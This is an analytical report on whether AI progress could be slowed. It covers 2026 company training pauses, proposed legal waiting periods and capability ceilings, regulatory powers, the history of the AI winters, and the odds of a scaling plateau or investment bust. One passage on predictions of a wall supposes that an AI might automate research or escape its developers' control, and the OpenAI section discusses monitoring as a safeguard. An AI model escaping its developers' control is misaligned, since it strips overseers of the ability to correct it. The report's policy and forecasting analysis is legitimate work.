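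Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company may extend the delay beyond January if security and alignment are not good enough by then. Anthropic had also recently paused general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

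| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release, and the largest planned run | Other training | Two weeks, somewhat longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | No new date |
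| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | At least six weeks |

Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that the smaller-scale research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic released two frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

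Outsiders can do little to check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. If so, the delay set the company back by much less than six weeks.

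### Whether these pauses count as slowdowns

These pauses were too short to count as slowdowns. Suppose Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and spent the other 46 improving its models at the pace METR measured, 1.9 times the earlier rate. Its average pace for the year would still be about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

A longer pause by one company would not help much either if its rivals continued. If the leading company stops for d months and its nearest rival is m months behind, the rival reaches the same point after m months. The pause delays the frontier by at most the smaller of d and m. The leading American companies are so close together that even a ten-year pause by one of them would cause a delay of only a few months. The delay could be longer if rivals also paused or if they depended heavily on the leader's ideas.

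The staff transfers may matter more than the lost weeks. Dozens of Anthropic's technical employees have already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work, are due to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A hundred people working for six weeks provide about 12 person-years of labour, and far more if they stay in their new jobs. But this work is safety engineering, and the pauses did very little for research agendas that need years.

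### What forecasters expected

In late 2025, forecasters thought even a brief pause was unlikely soon. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all …* (2024) asked whether any of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. By mid-November 2025, the combined prediction from 85 forecasters was 2.5 per cent, with a range of 1 to 5 per cent.

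That figure is weaker evidence against company pauses than it looks, because the question had only about seven weeks left to run. A constant 2.5 per cent chance in every seven-week period would add up to about 18 per cent a year. Forecasters probably believed the annual chance was lower than that, since people often leave old predictions in place and rarely distinguish between very small probabilities.

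The answer depends as much on the question's wording as on its deadline. Anthropic delayed one model's pretraining for safety reasons, but that might not count as a pause of all runs above a certain size. OpenAI's September pause comes closer, but OpenAI defined it by the models' capability, so a question about size might still exclude it. If the question had been whether a leading company would delay a major training run by a month, the answer for 2026 would clearly have been yes. The headline question also set no minimum length, so a "yes" could have meant a pause of a week.

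### A waiting period set by law

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to study. His plan starts with giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

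In his second essay, an outline for American legislation, Amodei adds a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment.

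A legal waiting period needs a starting date that a company cannot fake. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a system in which the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and the clock would start when the auditor received it. Until the period ended, the developer could only test that version for safety or continue training it. The minimum might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some faults take longer to appear. annawang decided against also blocking further training, partly because developers might respond by submitting fewer versions for testing.

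The rule would delay superintelligence only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model. It is still small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

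A straight line through those two results implies that a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months, and that a full year's delay would require a wait of about six months. annawang mentions a much stricter version from the AI Futures Project, in which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. On the same line, a nine-month wait would delay superintelligence by about a year and a half. This is a crude extrapolation from one model, but it suggests that Amodei's opening figure would not produce the year or two of delay he wants unless the agency extended the wait considerably.

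Another part of his proposal could cause a longer delay by letting regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he leaves the agency to set the thresholds and doesn't suggest any. A block would last until the developer met the safety standard, which could take weeks or years depending on how strict the standard was.

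### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, since people might lose control of even a well-aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

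OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each next piece of text before seeing it. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and there are N pieces, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave prediction scores for the company's main test data, where lower is better, in a post of 22 November, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) summarises. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent for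 GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the mathematics model, and would reach about 50 per cent in the range where OpenAI expects the further abilities.

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to staying above a common value until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A pause that ends with a research result could last years if the result is hard to get, so this is, on paper, the more promising proposal for slow research.

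Pachocki admits, however, that the metric is weak. Companies use different test data, and written-out reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more powerful system. UA.News adds that OpenAI does not explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Without enforcement, it would amount to a voluntary pause by several companies.

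### Who can already delay a model

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can demand that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market, and it can fine companies that refuse. These powers could delay a European release, but an American company could keep training the model at home and using it internally.

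American states have less power over timing. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described the main state laws, passed by California, New York and Illinois, as transparency legislation. Such laws can reveal that a company is taking a risk, but they do not require it to get permission before training. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, does not require this either, because it is voluntary.

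The US government has nevertheless delayed models by other means. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The episode shows that the government can act quickly without a new law and can easily reverse itself. Both measures limited who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

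### Objections to compulsory delay

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were sincere. But a sincere proposal can still keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that rules suited to companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check.

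Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so it should not burden small firms. A company approaching the frontier for the first time would still face costs that the current leaders can more easily afford. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the claim of regulatory capture because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public.

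Other critics think the rules would be too weak. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports and audits but expects companies to find ways around them. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its real decisions. He also says companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they were promised, because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A waiting period is easier to audit, because counting days is simpler than judging whether a safety case is convincing.

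Antitrust law is an obstacle to voluntary coordination because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law ordering every company to wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a private agreement.

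Companies want everyone to slow down together because they fear losing ground to rivals. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a less careful competitor does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make disaster more likely, even though it already finds a 20 per cent chance alarming. The argument depends on the company being right that it is more careful than its competitors, which every company has reason to believe about itself.

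Investors have not yet punished Anthropic for delaying the training of its latest AI model. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

### How likely is a brake that adds a year or more?

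Congress is now more likely to pass a binding law than it was in the summer. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. But President Trump opposes such restrictions, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Unless he changes his mind, a strong law may not pass until a new president takes office in January 2029.

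A law would also have to cause a long delay, but the main American proposal begins with a wait that would add four to six months. Regulators could go further by extending the wait or refusing to let a model cross a threshold. Europe's moratorium on new genetically modified crops is a precedent for a delay of several years.

Foreign competitors limit the effect of an American brake, just as rivals limit the effect of a company pause. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a brake in the United States alone would delay the worldwide frontier by a year at most. But they might slow down, since they rely partly on learning from American models, and thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier very far after catching up. In that case, an American brake of two or three years could delay the frontier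 by more than a year, even without a treaty.

No past case allows a direct estimate of the probability, but a rough calculation shows which guesses matter. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States passes a law with real power to block training before 2030, a 20 per cent chance that regulators then use it to hold back American companies for well over a year, and a 50 per cent chance that at least a year of that delay remains despite foreign competition. The chance of all three is 3 per cent. Even if the law were certain to pass, the combined chance would be only 10 per cent.

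The second guess is the hardest to defend. Every compulsory delay so far has ended within weeks, but officials have never had a law designed to impose one, and they could become much stricter if the public were frightened.

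## AI winters as a reference class

Treaties, laws and company pauses all require someone to decide to slow AI down. AI research has also lost money and prestige without any such decision, most famously in the 1970s and the late 1980s. These periods, called AI winters, are the closest historical cases to a scaling plateau or an investment bust. The EA Forum's *AI winter* dates them to 1974–80 and 1987–93, but historians disagree about both date ranges.

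### The first winter

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. By the early 1970s the reasons for slow progress were clearer. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that many of the problems AI researchers had chosen were hard in a precise mathematical sense. The number of possibilities to search grew explosively with the size of the problem, so faster computers did not help much.

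In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on artificial intelligence to Britain's Science Research Council, which published it the next year. He wrote that in automated theorem proving the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power" (quoted in Agar 2020, *What is science for?*). This closely resembles what people now call a scaling plateau. Lighthill approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding work meant to join the two into a general science of intelligence.

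The report was less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. Haigh goes further and says the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished since his report, but he was not a neutral judge. A review that year recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

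In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. Vietnam-era legislation required the military to fund only research with a direct military use. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* dates this restriction to 1969, while Haigh dates it to 1973. At first the restriction changed the conditions of funding more than the amount. Lawrence Roberts, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1969, demanded more reports and tangible results, but funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. After Lighthill's report and a similar American review, DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in particular.

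The loss that is easiest to measure in dollars was in speech recognition. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971 and intended to fund five more. One of the resulting systems, Harpy, came close to meeting the programme's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, some DARPA managers considered the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled the second five years, which would have provided another $15 million at the same rate.

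So technical disappointment came before the cuts in both countries, but politics and the wishes of particular funders also contributed.

Large-scale funding for AI returned in 1983, after Japan had announced an ambitious computing project and American researchers warned that Japan would overtake the United States. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Program, planned at $1 billion over ten years, and Britain launched a £350 million programme. Companies were also investing in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

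### The second winter

Researchers foresaw trouble. In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference that excessive expectations could end in disaster, with every startup failing and no money for anything connected with AI. The next year, a US government study called expert systems the first real commercial products of AI research but said fixing their weaknesses would require fundamental breakthroughs.

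The most famous expert system worked out the correct parts for customers' orders at the computer manufacturer DEC. The company said that this and a related program saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Few other companies could afford that, and a shortage of specialists had driven up wages.

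The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. These were expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. Cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become good enough to replace them. The failure was more commercial than scientific, since people could run much the same software on the workstations.

Government funding took longer to fall. According to the National Academies, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988, after the Lisp machine market had collapsed. But DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, while its applied spending rose. The agency had also abandoned its main self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987, and it soon shifted its attention to high-performance computing. Between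 1991 and 1996, the DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year, a 37 per cent cut. This budget also covered other computing research, so the cut to AI alone may have been larger or smaller.

In the second winter, then, the technical weaknesses were known first, private customers left next, and public funders followed over several years.

The field recovered through neural networks, which had been mostly ignored during the expert-system boom. In 2012 a network called AlexNet easily won a major image recognition contest. It ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of computing power. Ordinary computers had kept improving during the winter, so the hardware was ready when researchers had better methods. That resembles a compute overhang, although nobody had built the hardware for a future AI boom.

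### How long the winters lasted

| Measure | First winter | Second winter |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dates | 1974–80 (6 years) | 1987–93 (6 years) |
| Haigh's judgement | No general winter | A two-decade slump |
| Participation by researchers | Rose throughout | Fell from 1986 to about 1999, and fully recovered in the early 2010s |

Haigh's main evidence for the 1970s is the membership of the leading American society for AI researchers, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the winter. Membership was cheap and doesn't measure the quality of anyone's research, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a collapsing field. He suggests that the famous laboratories suffered most, and that people from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs of the period.

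The second winter is better documented, but its length depends on the measure. Attendance at AI conferences took about 25 years to return to its peak. By then, researchers had spread over about a dozen specialist conferences, so the earlier and later figures don't cover exactly the same field. Haigh also notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so this winter did not reach every country.

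### Which research survived

Probabilistic reasoning did well during an AI winter. In the mid-1980s, Judea Pearl at UCLA was developing Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. He published his main book on them in 1988, as the expert-system industry was failing. Within a few years, leading AI researchers had adopted a probabilistic approach. The work was mostly mathematical and did not depend on Lisp machines or a large military project.

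Research on neural networks fared worse. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the simplest kind could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and most computer science departments lost interest. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's histories, the research continued in engineering schools, often under names such as pattern recognition, and later in psychology. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers.

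Neural network theory took few resources to develop, but useful networks needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had. Bell Labs began work on reading handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and a commercial cheque-reading machine used the result in 1996. AlexNet came 26 years after the backpropagation paper.

Some expensive research survived too, usually because its sponsor had a separate reason to fund it. In the 1970s IBM hoped that speech recognition would create a new market for its mainframes. Its researchers trained a statistical model partly on 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust defence. By 1984 the system could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

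James and Janet Baker kept working on a similar approach by changing sponsors. They started in DARPA's speech programme at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM, and then joined a subsidiary of Exxon, which soon left the speech business. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which relied on custom projects and government contracts until it released a successful dictation program in 1997.

The makers of Lisp machines had no such alternative once customers could buy something cheaper. SRI's robotics research shrank when DARPA turned against it, although the planning methods developed for its robot Shakey lasted. DARPA's self-driving vehicle project ended, but researchers later built on work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon.

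A project can outlast its sponsor without succeeding. Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules, was estimated to need 2,000 person-years of work when it began. It moved to a private company in 1994 as the consortium behind it broke up, and it has since grown to 30 million rules. It still has not produced the general learner that its founder wanted.

### What this suggests about cheap theory

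Bayesian networks and backpropagation are encouraging examples for agent theory because, like them, it needs little equipment. A bust might even help such work. Haigh thinks AI became more varied in its second winter because researchers lost faith in the dominant approach and had room for new ideas.

However, theory can lose its funding even when it is cheap. When money was tight, funders tended to protect applied research. DARPA shifted towards research with military uses in the 1970s, and in 1988 it cut basic AI research while increasing applied spending. A funder who did the same today would probably keep safety engineering and drop agent theory.

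Established professors mostly kept their jobs in the second winter, but grants became harder to get, and there were fewer openings for doctoral students and junior researchers. Theorists at small nonprofits, without tenure to carry them through a bust, may have to leave the field. Training new agent theorists takes years, so a bust could give the field more time but leave it with fewer people to do the research.

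Funders also have to decide when slow research has failed. In a debate with Lighthill, John McCarthy, another founder of AI, defended the field by pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy recalled the exchange in a note preserved by SAILDART (1990), an archive of Stanford AI files, and added that Lighthill's colleagues had not given up and had since advanced considerably. Agent theorists may need to make a similar argument, and a sponsor short of money would have little patience for it.

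As with the moratoria, the best-known cases are a biased sample. People remember Bayesian networks and neural networks because both eventually worked. Artificial life, which tried to study evolution in self-reproducing programs, was fashionable in the early 1990s and then faded as a unified field. The successful theories could also be shown to work in products, whereas agent theory is meant for systems that don't exist yet.

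### Do winters count as slowdowns?

People usually define an AI winter by a loss of money and interest, which does not always slow the growth of frontier capabilities.

In the 1970s the number of researchers grew quickly despite the cuts. Falling conference attendance suggests that academic activity declined in the second winter, but the number of American AI-related patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. The National Academies caution that changes in patent rules contributed to the rise, and patents don't measure frontier capability. IBM's speech recognition and Bell Labs' digit recognition improved through the worst years.

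Nobody in either winter measured AI capabilities with benchmarks like today's, so we can't know how far progress fell below its earlier trend. Frontier AI also depended much less on money then. A professor could make an important advance with a few students and an ordinary computer, while a frontier model now needs a large data centre. A funding collapse the size of the one in 1987 would therefore probably slow capabilities more today than it did then.

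### Will winters recur?

Technology's Stories, a publication on the history of technology, divides AI's past into three booms and argues that the promises made in the first two were essential to funding but rarely kept. If investors in the present boom are also paying for results that nobody has delivered yet, they could lose faith in the same way, and another winter could follow.

According to Haigh, early AI was so vulnerable because the work was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and had produced little that companies could sell. Only the last of these has clearly changed, since AI companies now have large revenues. A few companies still train the frontier models, at enormous cost, so a small number of investors could have a large effect.

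The best reason to think this boom differs is that deep learning is more general than expert systems were. Specialists had to write and maintain each expert system's rules, usually for one narrow job. One neural network method can work for images, speech and text with far less redesign. Customers who already rely on deep learning products are unlikely to abandon them just because investors are disappointed.

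But revenue does not rule out a bust. Expert systems also had paying customers, one of which reported large savings. Research continued through both AI winters, though, so the winters are stronger evidence that investment will fall sharply at some point than that AI research will stop.

### The naive rate

A forecaster might start with two winters in the 70 years since the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. If winters begin at random at a constant rate, and n of them began in T years, the chance that at least one begins in the next ten years is

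P = 1 − e^(−10n/T)

With two winters in 70 years, this is 25 per cent. Other reasonable counts give very different answers.

| What is counted | Winters | Years | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both winters, since 1956 | 2 | 70 | 25% |
| The same, leaving out the 12 years spent in winter | 2 | 58 | 29% |
| Only the second winter, as Haigh's account implies | 1 | 70 | 13% |
| Both winters, plus the 1966 collapse of US funding for machine translation | 3 | 70 | 35% |
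| From 1974 to 1993 only | 2 | 19 | 65% |
| Since 1993 only | 0 | 33 | 0% |

Even with a fixed window, two events are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first row runs from about 3 to 64 per cent. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because a winter can begin only after a boom.

If we count booms instead of years, another winter looks almost certain, because on the usual account both earlier booms ended in one. We still can't predict when it would start. The first boom lasted 18 years, from 1956 to 1974, and the second about seven, from 1980 to 1987. The present one has lasted 14 years if it began with AlexNet.

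For slow research, the length of a winter matters as much as its probability. On the usual dates, neither winter lasted the ten years or more that agent theory would probably need, so the historical rate of long enough winters is zero. If Haigh is right about a two-decade slump, there has been one long enough winter in 70 years, which implies a 13 per cent chance of another in the next decade. That is just above the 12 per cent at which agent theory became the better choice in the worked example, but the comparison holds only if a funding slump that long would also slow frontier capabilities.

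## How likely a scaling plateau or an investment bust is now

The AI winters suggest that investors will lose faith in AI again at some point, but they don't show when. AI capabilities were still improving steadily at the latest measurements in 2026, while AI funding had begun to look less secure.

### What would cause a plateau

One possible cause is a shortage of good training data. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how this might happen. Companies use up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial data proves too costly and ineffective to replace it. They then rely more on reinforcement learning, with software that checks a model's answers. But every subject needs its own software, and models learn to pass the checks without mastering the task.

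Returns to compute might also fall, and by one measure they are already low. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used to train it. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Progress has continued because companies kept multiplying their compute, and because a small improvement in prediction can bring a large improvement in ability.

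A shortage of chips or electricity would look like a scaling plateau to outsiders, even though models would still improve if companies could get more compute. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that a power shortage and higher borrowing costs have already made new data centres slower and more expensive to build. Local opposition is growing too. In the November elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres favoured restrictions, according to a JM Financial broker note cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026).

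A study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that developers could probably overcome each of the limits on compute, power and data up to 2030. Google DeepMind commissioned the study, which came out before the votes.

### What the capabilities index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

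So there was no plateau in the period the index covers. Progress with the older kind of model was less than half as fast (6 versus 14), and a new method made up the difference, which is one way to avoid a plateau. People who expect current methods to run out can cite the slower rate, and people who expect researchers to find replacements can cite the faster one.

The straight line doesn't show that progress would continue without the growth in funding and computing power that came with it. If that growth stopped, progress could slow even if the technology hadn't changed.

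The index would also be slow to reveal a plateau. The 90 per cent confidence range for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is about 5 points wide, which is more than four months of progress at the current rate. Globaia, which charts the index, says that its scale is arbitrary and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results. A long gap between records need not mean a plateau either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the index as the longest of any model, and progress resumed afterwards.

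A model can score well on the index and still lack an important ability. In July, Epoch AI introduced a benchmark that tests whether AI can learn from experience in a complex board game, and early results suggested that it has trouble doing so. Progress is easier to achieve and measure where software can check the answers. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up, its measures included a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

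### Predictions of a wall

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has co-founded a company to develop an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in being right. Toby Ord has stressed how much compute each further improvement takes. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the subject, he said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

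Similar predictions have a poor record. The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. In autumn 2024, news headlines announced the end of scaling just as reasoning models were becoming dominant. In the Centre for Future Generations scenario, American investment stalls and capabilities level off by late 2026, and neither has happened. The think tank presented this as one of five plausible futures, so it isn't a failed forecast, but it shows how reasonable an early plateau could seem.

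This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date in the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence that no plateau will come, since someone can get the timing wrong several times and still be right that one is coming. Ord's argument also gets stronger as spending grows, because multiplying compute again becomes harder to pay for.

Even if LeCun is right, AI development may not slow down in a way that matters for safety. An AI might fall short of human-level intelligence in his sense and still automate most AI research or escape its developers' control. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, think AI's contribution to research will speed up progress before any such limit appears.

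### Spending, revenue and losses

Companies plan to spend more on AI in 2027 than in 2026. JM Financial expects the four largest American cloud companies to spend about $730 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027. The investment bank Jefferies cites a 2027 figure of more than $1.04 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak* (2026). UBS, which counts AI spending more broadly, forecasts $1 trillion for 2026, $1.4 trillion for 2027 and $1.5 trillion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026).

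The cloud companies can no longer pay for all of this out of current earnings. In the September quarter, capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded their operating cash flow. They can borrow the rest, but Jefferies notes that investors have demanded higher returns on the companies' bonds since October.

The finances of the two leading AI developers differ a good deal.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
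|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Latest reported loss | $81 billion net in the first half of 2026 | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss in the third quarter |
| Commitments to buy computing power | About $800–900 billion | About $750 billion |
| Recent valuation | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

Anthropic says its quarterly revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. Over $72 billion of its half-year loss came from revaluing convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Without that revaluation, the loss was about $9 billion. OpenAI's figure in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* (2026) leaves out another $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

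OpenAI is in the weaker position. Its annualised revenue, a projection from current sales, was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (The Standard, *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

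If OpenAI's computing commitments fall due evenly over the four years to 2030, they will cost nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current annualised revenue. The company says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is unlikely to run out of money within months.

### The stock market in late 2026

Investors are still willing to finance a frontier developer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest stock market listing ever, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised in June. Anthropic's shares later fell below their listing price, but by 3 December they were 45 per cent above it.

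Some of the money came from companies that profit when Anthropic spends it. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Google and other suppliers among the buyers of a further $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Their investment is weaker evidence of confidence than the same sum from investors who don't sell to the company.

OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but in November it raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. By late November the main index of American chip companies was 40 per cent below its 2026 peak, although Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year. JM Financial blames the fall on higher borrowing costs, political resistance to data centres and doubts about how companies finance them, rather than on falling profits.

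UBS thinks delayed projects and takeovers of weaker firms are more likely than a broad collapse in spending. Five large companies account for 80 per cent of the spending it counts, while the heavily indebted specialists that rent out AI computing power account for about 8 per cent. Jefferies, however, thinks the investment cycle could end much earlier than people expect. JM Financial expects the next big test in late January, when the cloud companies start to announce their 2027 budgets.

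### What happens to compute if spending stops rising

The compute that companies buy each year grows with their spending and with the amount of compute a dollar buys. UBS expects spending to rise by 40 per cent in 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar also buys 40 per cent more compute each year. Annual purchases would then nearly double (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). If spending stopped rising, growth in purchases would fall from 96 to 40 per cent a year.

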